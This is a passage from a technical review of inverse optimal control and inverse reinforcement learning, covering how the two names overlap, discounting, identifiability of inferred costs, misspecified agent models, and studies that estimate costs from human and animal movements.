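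Other sources distinguish inverse optimal control from inverse reinforcement learning. The historical review *From inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning* (Ab Azar, Shahmansoorian and Davoudi, 2020) divides inverse optimal control into a classic branch for control systems and a modern branch, inverse reinforcement learning, for machine learning. Adams and colleagues describe inverse optimal control as essentially the continuous version of inverse reinforcement learning, with a state-space model in place of a Markov decision process. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the problem of inferring an agent's constraints with inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning separately.

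Arora and Doshi draw the oddest distinction. They write that both fields start from recorded states and actions, but that inverse optimal control learns a function from states to actions. That describes behaviour cloning, whereas Kalman started with such a function and looked for the cost. The estimation methods in the last two sections also return costs.

Work in both fields contradicts the most common proposal for distinguishing them, which is that inverse optimal control needs a model of the plant and inverse reinforcement learning does not. In the founding papers of inverse reinforcement learning, Ng and Russell's algorithms all need transition probabilities, and Russell's definition includes a model of the environment. In inverse optimal control, Yu, Feng and colleagues use a convex method to estimate the plant along with the cost, which they call "model-free inverse optimal control"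 in their paper's title.

Continuous time and continuous states don't reliably separate inverse reinforcement learning from inverse optimal control either. *Inverse reinforcement learning in continuous time and space* (2018) uses the newer name for systems described by differential equations, and traces the problem back to the linear-quadratic regulator. Dvijotham and Todorov used the older name, inverse optimal control, for discrete-time Markov decision processes. The overlap is clearest in two recent papers, by Kamoutsi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Both study stochastic systems in discrete time, describe behaviour by discounted visits, write the forward problem as a linear programme and derive the cost from its optimality conditions. Kamoutsi and colleagues call this inverse reinforcement learning, while Wang and colleagues call it inverse optimal control. The methods differ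 in how they handle the infinitely many inequalities, with Kamoutsi and colleagues using random samples and Wang and colleagues using sums of squares.

The proposal about stability has more merit. According to Adams and colleagues, control theorists cared more about stability than optimality, and used a control Lyapunov function where machine learning used demonstrations. That is accurate for the spacecraft controller of Krstic and Tsiotras, but they were designing a controller, not explaining observed behaviour. The difference is therefore between those two problems, rather than between two names for the second. Nguyen and Dao, who do estimate a cost from data, accept only costs whose optimal control law is stabilising, even though their title uses the term "inverse reinforcement learning".

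Adams and colleagues conclude that the two fields have merged, and date this to a 2012 paper by Aghasadeghi and colleagues that replaced the known policy with recorded trajectories. The names had begun to mix by 2009, when Ziebart and colleagues published a maximum-entropy method as inverse optimal control, a year after publishing its first version as inverse reinforcement learning.

The purpose of the inference, whether to build a working controller or to learn an agent's true preferences, does not separate inverse reinforcement learning from inverse optimal control. Abbeel and Ng, who have "inverse reinforcement learning" in their title, do not need the true reward, but Kamoutsi and colleagues use the same term and want the cost for its own sake. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) looks for a cost whose optimal behaviour has the same average features as the observed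 behaviour, which is also Abbeel and Ng's criterion. Applications vary too. Arora and Doshi's list includes a helicopter that learned aerobatics from a pilot, with a reward built from 24 features, and a robot that learned the preferences of patrolling guards in order to slip past them.

Readers should therefore ignore the name and check what a paper's method starts from, what it assumes about the plant, and whether the cost is the goal or only a step towards a policy.

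### Discounting and stability

Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, and inverse reinforcement learning tends to do the same, whereas Kalman and most later control theorists did not. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Discount Factor for Continuous and Discrete-Time Control-Affine Systems*, Rodrigues (2022) works out the inverse design problem with discounting.

In continuous time, a cost t units ahead counts e^(−ρt) times its face value. (Rodrigues writes γ for this rate, but a larger rate means less patience, the opposite of the γ used so far.) The left-hand side of the HJB equation changes from zero to ρV. If the designer chooses V = x'Px, the plant dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u and the effort cost u'Ru, the state cost must be

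l(x) = ρx'Px − 2x'Pf(x) + x'Pg(x)R⁻¹g(x)'Px.

The last two terms are the same as in the undiscounted design, and discounting adds ρV. Because ρV is never negative, more feedback laws qualify as optimal.

The unstable plant dx/dt = x + u shows how many more feedback laws can be optimal with discounting. With V = kx² and R = 1, the law is u = −kx and the state cost is k(k − 2 + ρ)x². Without discounting, k must be at least 2 to keep the state cost nonnegative, as in Kalman's test. With ρ = 1, the gain of 1.5 that failed the test is optimal for the cost 0.75x² + u². With ρ = 2, every positive gain gives a nonnegative state cost. Even u = −0.01x is then optimal, for the cost 0.0001x² + u², although the state grows like e^(0.99t). The total discounted cost stays finite because discounting shrinks future costs slightly faster than the growing state raises them.

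Rodrigues proves more generally that if f stretches distances by at most a factor L, measured in the norm that P defines, then any ρ of at least 2L keeps the state cost from being negative. This makes it easy to find an optimal law, but optimality no longer implies stability. Rodrigues guarantees stability only when there is no discounting and the state cost is positive away from the equilibrium. Inferring a discounted reward from a machine's behaviour therefore doesn't establish that optimising this reward will keep the machine stable.

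In the discrete-time version, when V is quadratic, the controller needs to optimise only one step ahead, and its input is the solution of a small least-squares problem. When the penalty on effort is small, the controller brings the next state as close to zero as the input allows.

Rodrigues also maps the optimal control problem to an equivalent reinforcement learning problem and suggests that knowing the form of V could help a learning algorithm. This connects inverse optimal design to ordinary rather than inverse reinforcement learning, because the method starts from a chosen V and uses no demonstrations.

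### Rewards from neural networks

Most of the methods so far need someone to list the features. In the mid-2010s researchers began training neural networks to compute the reward directly from the state or from an image. Wulfmeier and colleagues did this in 2015, using the maximum-entropy likelihood as the training objective, and published an application to path planning in 2017. The normalising sum Z over all trajectories was hard to compute, because backward recursion cannot be used for a robot arm with an unknown plant.

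*Guided cost learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) estimates Z by sampling trajectories from the robot's current policy and weighting each one to correct for how likely that policy was to produce it. Low-cost trajectories contribute most to Z, but a poor policy rarely produces them, so the method trains the policy alongside the cost. The cost network learns to assign lower cost to demonstrations than to the robot's own attempts, and the policy learns to lower its cost, which produces better samples for estimating Z.

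This alternation resembles Abbeel and Ng's rounds. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* helps explain why. The "reward" in each of those rounds works as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy the apprentice has tried, and the apprentice then looks for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) makes this explicit by training one neural network to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's and a second to produce actions that the first classifies as the expert's.

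A classifier of this kind is a poor record of what the expert wanted. If the expert takes an action three times as often as the learner does, the ideal classifier gives the expert a probability of 0.75. Once the learner has caught up, the probability is 0.5 for every action, and nothing remains to distinguish good actions from bad ones. *Learning robust rewards with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (2018) avoids this by fixing the form of the classifier as

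D = exp(r)/(exp(r) + π),

where π is the learner's known probability of the action and r is a trainable function. When D reaches one half, r equals log π, so it still ranks the actions after training ends. Separating the reward itself from its long-term consequences takes further restrictions on r.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work returns to the control theorists' setting with fewer assumptions. In *Data-driven inverse optimal control for continuous-time nonlinear systems*, Asl, Le and Uchibe (2026) recover the cost of a deterministic nonlinear plant from an expert's recorded states and inputs, without a model of the plant. They also treat the two names as synonyms. They split the unknowns into two groups and estimate one from the expert's policy and the other from the HJB equation. The 2025 preprint of the same title lists the practical gains over earlier methods. Only the model-free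 version of the algorithm solves a forward problem, and it does so once, at the start. The algorithm also handles several inputs with unknown effort weights, and never has to run an unfinished policy on the real system, where it might be unstable.

Other researchers have dropped the assumption of a single fixed reward. Ke (2025), in *Inverse reinforcement learning with switching rewards and history dependency for studying behaviors*, lets the reward change over time in order to study animals whose motives shift.

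*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, connects inverse reinforcement learning with the economic models that grew out of work such as Rust's. In those models, people plan ahead, and random factors that the economist cannot observe affect the appeal of each option. Under the usual assumption about how these factors are distributed, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its value, the same formula that machine-learning researchers derived from maximum entropy.

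## Why many costs explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell had to add a criterion to pick one reward, and the estimation methods need a normalisation. Better data can remove some of this ambiguity, but some remains even when the feedback law is known exactly. If the agent may be irrational, some remains even after observing it on every possible plant.

### When two costs share a law

Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for two costs to give the same feedback law on the same plant. One can obtain conditions of this kind from the pair of equations in Casti's earlier note. Suppose the law μ minimises both ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, with value functions V₁ and V₂. Let δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ and W = V₁ − V₂. Both costs satisfy the two equations, so subtracting one pair from the other gives

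δ + ∇W·f = 0,  ∂δ/∂u + (∂f/∂u)'∇W = 0,  both at u = μ(x).

Conversely, if μ is optimal for ℓ₂ and some W meets these conditions, μ satisfies the same two equations for ℓ₁. It is then also optimal for ℓ₁, provided that it brings the state to equilibrium and that μ(x) minimises ℓ₁ + ∇V₁·f and is not just a stationary point.

With W = 0, the two costs only have to agree, in value and in slope, at the inputs the control law produces. Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a² and a⁴, where a is the action. Both costs are minimised at a = 0, although a = 2 has cost 4 under the first and 16 under the second. An observer who sees only a = 0 cannot tell which cost is being minimised.

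In other cases, δ + ∇W·f is zero for every input. The two costs then differ by the same amount on every path from a given start to the equilibrium, so they rank those paths identically, and even observing the agent's mistakes would not distinguish the two costs.

### Constants, scales and missing evidence

The estimation methods already had to exclude constant costs and fix an overall scale. Adding a constant to any cost also changes no decision. (The exception is a task that the agent can end early, where a charge per step is a reason to finish.)

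Sometimes several parts of a cost can be rescaled independently without changing the optimal behaviour. Suppose a pilot controls both altitude and cabin temperature, neither affects the other, and no term in the cost combines them. The optimal control law minimises each part separately, so making the cabin part five times larger does not change the law. We therefore cannot infer from the pilot's behaviour how many metres of altitude error are as bad as one degree of temperature error.

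Costs that the agent cannot influence also have no effect on its behaviour. A driver can't change the wind, so a cost on strong wind alone does not affect the steering. The same is true of costs on states that the agent never reaches. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a less obvious case. Suppose a plant alternates between day and night whatever the agent does. Adding c to every daytime reward and subtracting c/γ from every night-time reward changes no decision, because each night-time reward comes one step later and counts γ times as much, so the two changes cancel.

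### The off-diagonal weight

The lane-keeping car, dy/dt = v and dv/dt = u, is a *double integrator*. As noted earlier, the gains (1, 2) leave a free term 2cyv in its cost, even with the weight on u² fixed at one. To see where the freedom comes from, write the value function as V = py² + 2k₁yv + k₂v². The optimal steering is u = −½ ∂V/∂v = −k₁y − k₂v, which does not involve p. Putting k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2 into the Riccati equation gives

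Q = [1, 2 − p; 2 − p, 2],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The diagonal is fixed, while the off-diagonal entry c = 2 − p can take any value for which Q stays non-negative, that is, c² ≤ 2.

From a starting position y₀, the free term adds −cy₀² to the total cost however the driver steers. The total cost of starting one metre off centre with v = 0 is p, which can be anything from 0.59 to 3.41. The driver's exact control law therefore determines how the driver corrects an error without determining how bad the error is, even relative to the cost of steering.

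The number of free terms grows with the difference between the number of state variables and the number of inputs. For a controllable plant with n state variables and m independent inputs, the gains do not depend on (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2 of the numbers in the value function, and each of these leaves one combination of the entries of Q free. A three-joint robot arm, with six state variables and three torques, has six free combinations.

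### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has the same result under another name. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell studied *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds extra rewards to speed up learning and wants to leave the best policy unchanged. They showed that this is safe if the extra reward has the form γΥ(s⁺) − Υ(s), where the *potential* Υ is any function of the state. The sum telescopes:

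Σ γ^t [γΥ(s_{t+1}) − Υ(s_t)] = −Υ(s₀).

The total extra reward depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose. With no discounting and very short steps, the extra reward becomes dΥ/dt. Choosing Υ = −cy² gives a reward of −2cyv, which is the car's free cost term with its sign reversed.

The control version allows fewer potentials because Kalman's setting excludes cost terms that multiply the input by the state. A potential of v² would add 2vu to the cost, and yv would add v² + yu. Among quadratic potentials, only y² avoids such a term, because the input cannot change position instantly.

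Shaping also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged for every plant, because the extra reward depends on the actual next state. The term 2cyv, by contrast, leaves it unchanged only if v is the rate of change of y.

### What a deadline adds

With a deadline, the gains change over time and provide more equations. For the car, the weights q₁ on y² and q₂ on v² are now unknown too, and the Riccati equation gives

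−dk₁/dt = p + c − k₁k₂,

−dk₂/dt = 2k₁ + q₂ − k₂²,

−dp/dt = q₁ − k₁².

An observer who measures both gains can calculate q₂ from the second equation and the sum p + c from the first. Since c is constant, the derivative of this sum is dp/dt, and the third equation then gives q₁. To separate p from c, the observer needs to know the cost on the final state. If there is none, p and both gains are zero at the deadline, so c is the rate at which k₁ is falling then.

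If the terminal cost is unknown, the ambiguity remains. With a deadline T, the integral of 2yv is y(T)² − y₀², so raising c by 1 and lowering the terminal cost's coefficient on y² by 1 changes the total cost only by −y₀². The starting point fixes that amount, so the optimal steering is the same at every moment.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) work out the general case in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*. The cost is defined by the matrices Q, R and F, where F weights the final state. The observer knows the plant and the exact gain matrix K(t) over the whole period.

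| Also known | Recovered uniquely | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Q and F | R | The rows of K(t) are linearly independent over the period |
| F | R | FB has as high a rank as there are inputs |
| R and F | Q | The plant is controllable |
| R and Q | F | The plant is controllable |
| R | Q and F | The plant is controllable and a further matrix has full column rank |

All the conditions are sufficient, and the one in the first row is also necessary. That condition fails, for instance, if two motors drive the same shaft and always share the torque in the same proportion. Li and colleagues had already shown that, for a controllable plant with R fixed, Q determines F.

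None of these results recovers all three matrices from the gains alone, and no method could, because multiplying all three by the same positive number leaves the gains unchanged. The rank condition in the last row can hold only if the plant has as many independent inputs as states, because every controllable plant with fewer independent inputs has a counterpart to the exchange between c and the final charge. Casti found the same requirement for problems without a deadline. A deadline therefore helps mainly when the observer knows the final charge or can relate it to Q, as Yu and Ni do.

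### Agents that choose at random

Random choices can make the cost easier to identify. An agent that chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(−a²) spreads its actions differently from one that uses exp(−a⁴), although both choose a = 0 most often.

Cao and colleagues (2021) assume an agent that maximises its discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, as in the maximum-entropy methods. The observer knows λ, γ, the transition probabilities and the policy π. The reward f then satisfies

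f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ Pr(s⁺ | s, a) v(s⁺),

where v is the agent's value function. They prove that any function v gives a reward that explains the policy, and that no other rewards do. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers and the policy determines n(k − 1) of them, leaving n free. Any two of these rewards differ by a shaping term, averaged over the next state. For this kind of agent, potentials are the whole ambiguity.

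The two-state example from the last section shows the ambiguity that remains. Suppose that the agent, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, chooses the action leading to state 2 with probability 0.8 in both states. The log-odds of this choice are ln 4 = 1.39. The agent may receive a reward of 1.39 for making the choice and nothing for where it ends up, or it may receive 1.54 for each step it spends in state 2, which is worth 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 one step ahead. Both rewards produce the same behaviour, so no recording of the agent can show which one it receives.

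Assuming that the reward depends only on the state would rule out the first explanation. Such a reward does not exist for every policy. If one exists and the plant is deterministic, the policy determines it up to an added constant exactly when all the states are *linked*. Two states are linked if the agent can reach each in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. In a plant that alternates between day and night, no daytime state is linked to a night-time one.

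### More discount factors, plants and starting points

A second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor also separates the two explanations. With γ = 0.25, an agent rewarded for its choices still picks state 2 with probability 0.8. If the agent is instead rewarded for being in state 2, the reward at the next step is worth only 0.25 × 1.54 = 0.39, and the probability falls to 0.6.

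In general, Cao and colleagues require two agents with the same reward, states and actions, whose discount factors or transition probabilities differ. Call these γ and Pr for one agent and γ̃ and P̃r for the other. The equation

w(s) − γ Σ Pr(s⁺ | s, a) w(s⁺) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃r(s⁺ | s, a) w̃(s⁺), for all s and a,

must have no solution in which both w and w̃ vary with the state. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant, or show that no common reward exists. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how identification fails: one potential on the first plant and another on the second turn the original reward into the same shaped reward. For a quadratic reward and a linear plant with one state and Gaussian noise, two different discount factors are always enough.

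Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. When they fitted rewards to one policy, with discount factor γ = 0.95, the results reproduced the behaviour almost exactly but did not match the true reward. When they added a second policy with γ = 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting guesses. However, they gave the method exact policies. If the two agents are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward.

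A deadline acts much like a second discount factor, because the agent cares less about the future as its time runs out. In the two-state example with no final reward, an agent rewarded for being in state 2 chooses at random on its last step, while one rewarded for its choices still picks state 2 with probability 0.8. The general theorem requires a reward that does not change over time and a known final reward. It also requires that the agent can reach every state at the same late step and that its action sequences produce enough different patterns of visits.

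Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an exact optimiser's behaviour across a suitable set of plants determines its state-only reward up to scale and an added constant.

Varying the starting point removes a different ambiguity, which comes from unvisited states. The coverage that Wang and colleagues (2025) require does this, but it does not separate a² from a⁴, and they leave identifiability to future research. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) studies large crowds in which each member responds to the crowd's average. The observer sees only the crowd's average and spread over time. Under a rank condition, these data determine the control that the crowd used from the recorded starting points, but predicting its control from a new starting point requires recovering more of the cost.

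### If the agent may be irrational

All these results assume that the agent optimises, exactly or with a known kind of randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer knows the plant and the policy perfectly, and must infer both p and R.

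Behaviour alone rules out no reward, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is. The driver who steers by u = −y − 2v may want to be in the centre of the lane and be good at steering, or may want to be in the ditch and be consistently bad at getting there. Watching the driver on other roads does not help, because a suitable planner exists for whatever the driver does on them.

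This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the inferred reward. A policy's *regret* is the amount by which it falls short of the best achievable total reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a helper adopts, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward that fits the behaviour.

The natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such pair yields the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a short program can also turn the policy into each of these pairs:

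- a planner that always follows this policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the same reward made negative.

These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The second is related to the cost (u − μ(x))², which makes any law μ optimal. Negating a sensible reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it receives also barely lengthens the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish what people want from its exact opposite. These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short.

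As the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. They argue that a sensible account must specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even for one person over time, so an account of someone's biases contains information that is not in the behaviour. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about likely rewards or reasonable planning that cannot come from observation alone.

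The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If people choose actions by planning towards a reward, the shortest program for their behaviour may work that way too, and the sensible pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones. But equal simplicity would not be enough to identify the sensible pair, and the reversed reward would remain a candidate either way.

Another reply is that the same argument would rule out finding the laws of physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and a degenerate division could write the whole history into the "law". If simplicity is enough to find the laws of physics, it may be enough to find preferences. One can answer that simplicity is not enough in physics either, or that the laws of physics compress the data far more than any known theory of what people want. I don't expect either side to settle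 this without a better account of how people plan.

In practice, researchers accept that behaviour alone does not determine preferences, and they add assumptions. Some estimate particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, along with the preferences. Others assume that the planner is close to rational but makes random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

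### Wrong assumptions about the agent

Adding an assumption helps only if it is roughly true. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how far an agent can depart from an assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. It covers exact optimality, maximum causal entropy and *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its long-run value.

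*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the optimality model tolerates no misspecification. In the heated room, for example, a single lapse distorted the estimate. The two random models tolerate several kinds of error. If an observer misjudges how random the agent is, for instance, the estimated reward has the wrong scale but still favours the right policies. These models also leave less ambiguity than the optimality model does, as long as the observer uses the reward only on the plant where the agent was recorded.

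Other errors are more serious. The robot in the corridor example stays at the wall with a discount factor of 0.9 but not with 0.95, so an observer who sees it stay and assumes 0.95 must reject the true cost. More generally, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a very mild error in the model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the reward.

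### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity about the cost matters when conditions change, but not when the goal is only to copy a controller on the same plant. Cao and colleagues (2021) connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people adjust their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour can mispredict their new behaviour.

Suppose the same driver moves to a car with more drag, so that dv/dt = u − v/2. The speed v is still the rate of change of y, so the free term 2cyv still integrates to a constant, and every value of c predicts the same new steering law.

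Now suppose the driver is steering a boat. Its sideways speed through the water is v, and a current carries it away from the middle of the channel at a speed equal to half its distance y from the middle, so dy/dt = v + y/2. The term 2cyv no longer integrates to a constant. Solving the Riccati equation for the boat, using three costs that all predict the gains (1, 2) on the road, gives the following results.

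| c | Gain on y | Gain on v | Slowest part of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −√2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | e^(−1.2t) |
| 0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | e^(−1.1t) |
| √2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | e^(−0.2t) |

The boat returns to the middle slightly faster than the car returned to its lane, or about five times more slowly, depending on c. We could not tell which prediction is right from any amount of road data, but we could determine c from the driver's gains in the boat.

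## Costs recovered from people and animals

In 1965, a year after Kalman's paper, Obermayer and Muckler tried to calculate what a human operator optimises. They studied *manual control*, in which someone watches an error on a display and moves a stick to keep it small. Engineers already suspected that such operators were optimising something, but McRuer and Krendel, whose model of human tracking was the most thoroughly tested at the time, wrote in 1957 that they would find it hard to say what the optimum was.

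Earlier researchers had guessed a cost and checked how well people did on it. In 1960 Leonard varied the parameters of published models of human tracking and found that the operators' mean squared error was usually close to the lowest achievable. The exception was aileron control in a simulated aircraft chase, where the subject used the ailerons loosely and concentrated on pitch. Two years later Roig compared an operator with a controller that minimised the same kind of error. The operator scored about as well as a heavily constrained version of the controller, but the two produced different movements over time. A good score on some cost is therefore weak evidence that a person was minimising it.

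### Working backwards from a model of the operator

Obermayer and Muckler started from linear models that others had fitted to recordings of people tracking a target. The simplest has a gain K₁, a lag T₁ and a reaction delay. They dropped the delay, on the grounds that it was inadvertent and no part of the attempt to track well. If the stick moves the marker directly, the rest of the model can be split into a plant and a feedback law,

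dx/dt = −ax + u,  u = −Kx,  with a = 1/T₁ and K = K₁/T₁.

They set R = 1. The remaining equations could not determine every entry of Q, so they also assumed that Q was diagonal, with no products of different state variables. In this first-order case P equals K, and the Riccati equation gives

Q = K(K + 2a).

The weights were positive in all the first-order cases, but the formula guarantees this because K and a are both positive. This is again the stable plant with one state, for which every non-negative gain passes Kalman's test. The "plant" here is also part of the person, since the lag belongs to the operator rather than the machine. Obermayer and Muckler had to decide which part of the operator's behaviour was bodily constraint and which was choice, and the weight depends on that decision.

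They were encouraged by Elkind and Forgie's 1959 report that an operator's gain times bandwidth stayed roughly constant as the target's motion changed. That product is K, and when K is much larger than 2a, a constant K means a nearly constant Q. But the weights that Obermayer and Muckler calculated for the first-order systems range from about 7 to 507, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed objective.

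In higher-order systems, the machine has its own dynamics and the state includes derivatives of the error. Many of the weights for these systems were negative, which would imply that the operator preferred some kinds of error. In all eight of Adams's fits, the third weight was negative and equal to minus twice the gain.

The lane-keeping example shows why this pattern arises. The car's weight on sideways speed is q₂ = k₂² − 2k₁. If the fitted driver model has no speed term, k₂ is zero and the weight is −2k₁, whatever the driver wants. Adams's model likewise has no term for the highest derivative, so its form determined the sign of the third weight regardless of the data.

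Obermayer and Muckler recognised that missing state variables were the likely cause. The operators may have responded to higher derivatives too weakly for the measurements to show it, or predicted them internally. To test this, the researchers added a response to a missing variable to one model, and a moderate response was enough to make the weights positive. The recordings could therefore hardly count as evidence against an optimal operator.

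They also offered other explanations. A method that allows only quadratic costs may misclassify someone who minimises absolute error as non-optimal. Conditions generally had only one subject each, and the instructions were to keep errors small, without specifying how much effort this was worth. They wrote that subjects would be doing "various different tasks at their own whimsy" until experimenters specified this.

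### Lists of candidate costs

Later researchers usually list several plausible costs and estimate the weight of each. For arm movements, *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* considers measures that earlier work had proposed one at a time, such as the smoothness of the hand's path and of the joint angles. According to *An inverse optimization approach to understand human acquisition of kinematic coordination*, the result was a mixture, with about 40 per cent of the weight on mechanical energy and 35 per cent on smoothness at the joints. These shares depend on which other costs are on the list, because weight can shift between correlated ones.

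Studies of walking show how unstable such weights can be. In 2010 Mombaur and colleagues modelled the path a person takes across a room to a given position and orientation. Their cost has terms for time, three kinds of acceleration, and facing away from the goal. Maroger, Stasse and Watier (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control to Model Human Trajectories During Locomotion*, fitted the same five terms to new data. They asked ten people to walk to a table from ten places, starting in four orientations at each, and averaged the ten paths for each of the 40 combinations. The table gives both sets of weights, rescaled so that time has a weight of one.

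| Term in the cost | Mombaur and colleagues | Maroger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 1 |
| Forward acceleration | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Turning acceleration | 1.7 | Almost 0 |
| Facing away from the goal | 5.2 | 1.3 |

The 2010 weights penalise sideways acceleration a little over half as heavily as forward acceleration, while the 2021 weights penalise it five times as heavily. The 2021 study was not an exact replication, because Maroger and colleagues replaced the requirement to arrive exactly at the goal with a penalty for missing it. But if the weights described what people in general care about when they walk, that change should not reverse their order. Three of the raw weights in the 2021 fit were 10.00 and another was 0.000001. These values look more like limits or starting values of the numerical search than preferences.

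The people also differed from one another. Their paths lay an average of 11 centimetres from the mean path, and the differences between subjects were statistically significant, although six of the ten subjects were indistinguishable. The average of several people's paths need not be optimal for any one person's cost. Maroger and colleagues tested the model on the same 40 average paths they had used to fit it, so the test does not show how well the model predicts new paths.

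A close match may be enough when the purpose is for a humanoid robot to anticipate a person's path. *Generation of human walking paths* also ranks three models by how closely they reproduce recorded paths. That is a sensible test for a path generator, but it provides little evidence of why the person chose the path.

### Noise, habit and bodily limits

Suppose someone has to move a cursor to a mark in a single movement, and always covers four fifths of the distance on average. An observer who assumes the cost (x + u)² + ru², where x is the starting distance and u the movement, gets u = −x/(1 + r) and concludes that r = 0.25. The person apparently dislikes effort. But that isn't the only explanation:

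- The person's hand is unsteady, with random errors half as large as the intended movement. The expected squared error is then (x + u)² + 0.25u², so falling short is the most accurate strategy even if effort costs nothing.
- The person sees the distance with an error of 0.5 metres and knows that the starting positions are spread around the mark with a standard deviation of one metre. The best estimate of the distance is four fifths of what the person sees.
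- The person learned to cover four fifths of the distance on some other device and still does so.
- The person's arm cannot move more than 0.8 metres, and the observer has only watched movements from one metre away.

Recording more than the average movement separates some of these explanations.

| Explanation | Average movement from 1 m and 2 m | Scatter from 1 m and 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of effort | 0.8 m, 1.6 m | None |
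| Unsteady hand | 0.8 m, 1.6 m | 0.4 m, 0.8 m |
| Blurred sight | 0.8 m, 1.6 m | 0.4 m, 0.4 m |
| Habit | 0.8 m, 1.6 m | None |
| Short reach | 0.8 m, 0.8 m | None |

An observer who includes noise in the model can therefore tell an unsteady hand from a dislike of effort, but can't use these data to tell a dislike of effort from habit, however many movements the person makes.

In *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) estimate costs using a model in which movement errors grow with the strength of the motor command, and perceptual errors grow with the size of what the person perceives. The person acts on a running estimate of the arm's state. The researchers cannot observe this estimate, so they track a probability distribution over what the person believes at each moment and look for the costs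 that make the recorded movement most likely.

They tested this on simulated reaching movements with three unknown weights, on effort and on the hand's velocity and acceleration at the end of the reach. When they ignored the noise that grows with the command, the error in the weights was about 65 times larger. Replacing it with constant noise of the right average size still made the error 26 times larger. They also fitted real reaches by a rhesus monkey, and simulations with the estimated weights resembled the recordings. But the data came from one animal, and they compared the simulations with the same recordings they had used for fitting. They assumed that the noise levels were known. If those values are wrong, the estimated effort weight will shift to compensate for part of the error, as in the cursor example.

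*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (2023) extends the approach to nonlinear systems. Its method recovered both the costs and the noise levels from simulated reaches with a two-joint arm. A comparison method with no explicit model of perception did much worse, particularly on the noise levels.

### Tracking with mistaken beliefs

People can also be wrong about the task. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) uses a task close to the one from 1965. A blurred blob moves randomly across a screen, and the subject follows it with a cursor. Straub and Rothkopf compared four models, each extending the one before.

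| Model | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Uncertainty about where the target is |
| Optimal actor | Uncertainty about the cursor, and variable movements |
| Bounded actor | A cost of moving |
| Subjective actor | Possibly mistaken beliefs about how the target moves |

In a reanalysis of recordings of three people, the subjective actor was by far the best model for all three, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility. Two of them seemed to believe that the target's velocity carried over from one moment to the next, which it did not. Someone with this belief will overshoot and have to correct, and an observer who assumed the person's beliefs were correct might attribute the overshooting to an odd preference.

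The people in this experiment had also taken a conventional vision test with the same blobs, which measured their perceptual uncertainty separately. Most other experiments lack this check. At the five higher contrasts, the subjective actor model's estimate of that uncertainty was on average 2.39 times the conventional one, and the ideal observer model's was 3.46 times. The original article gave these ratios as 1.20 and 1.73. Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *Correction*, explained that their code had multiplied by √2 instead of dividing by it.

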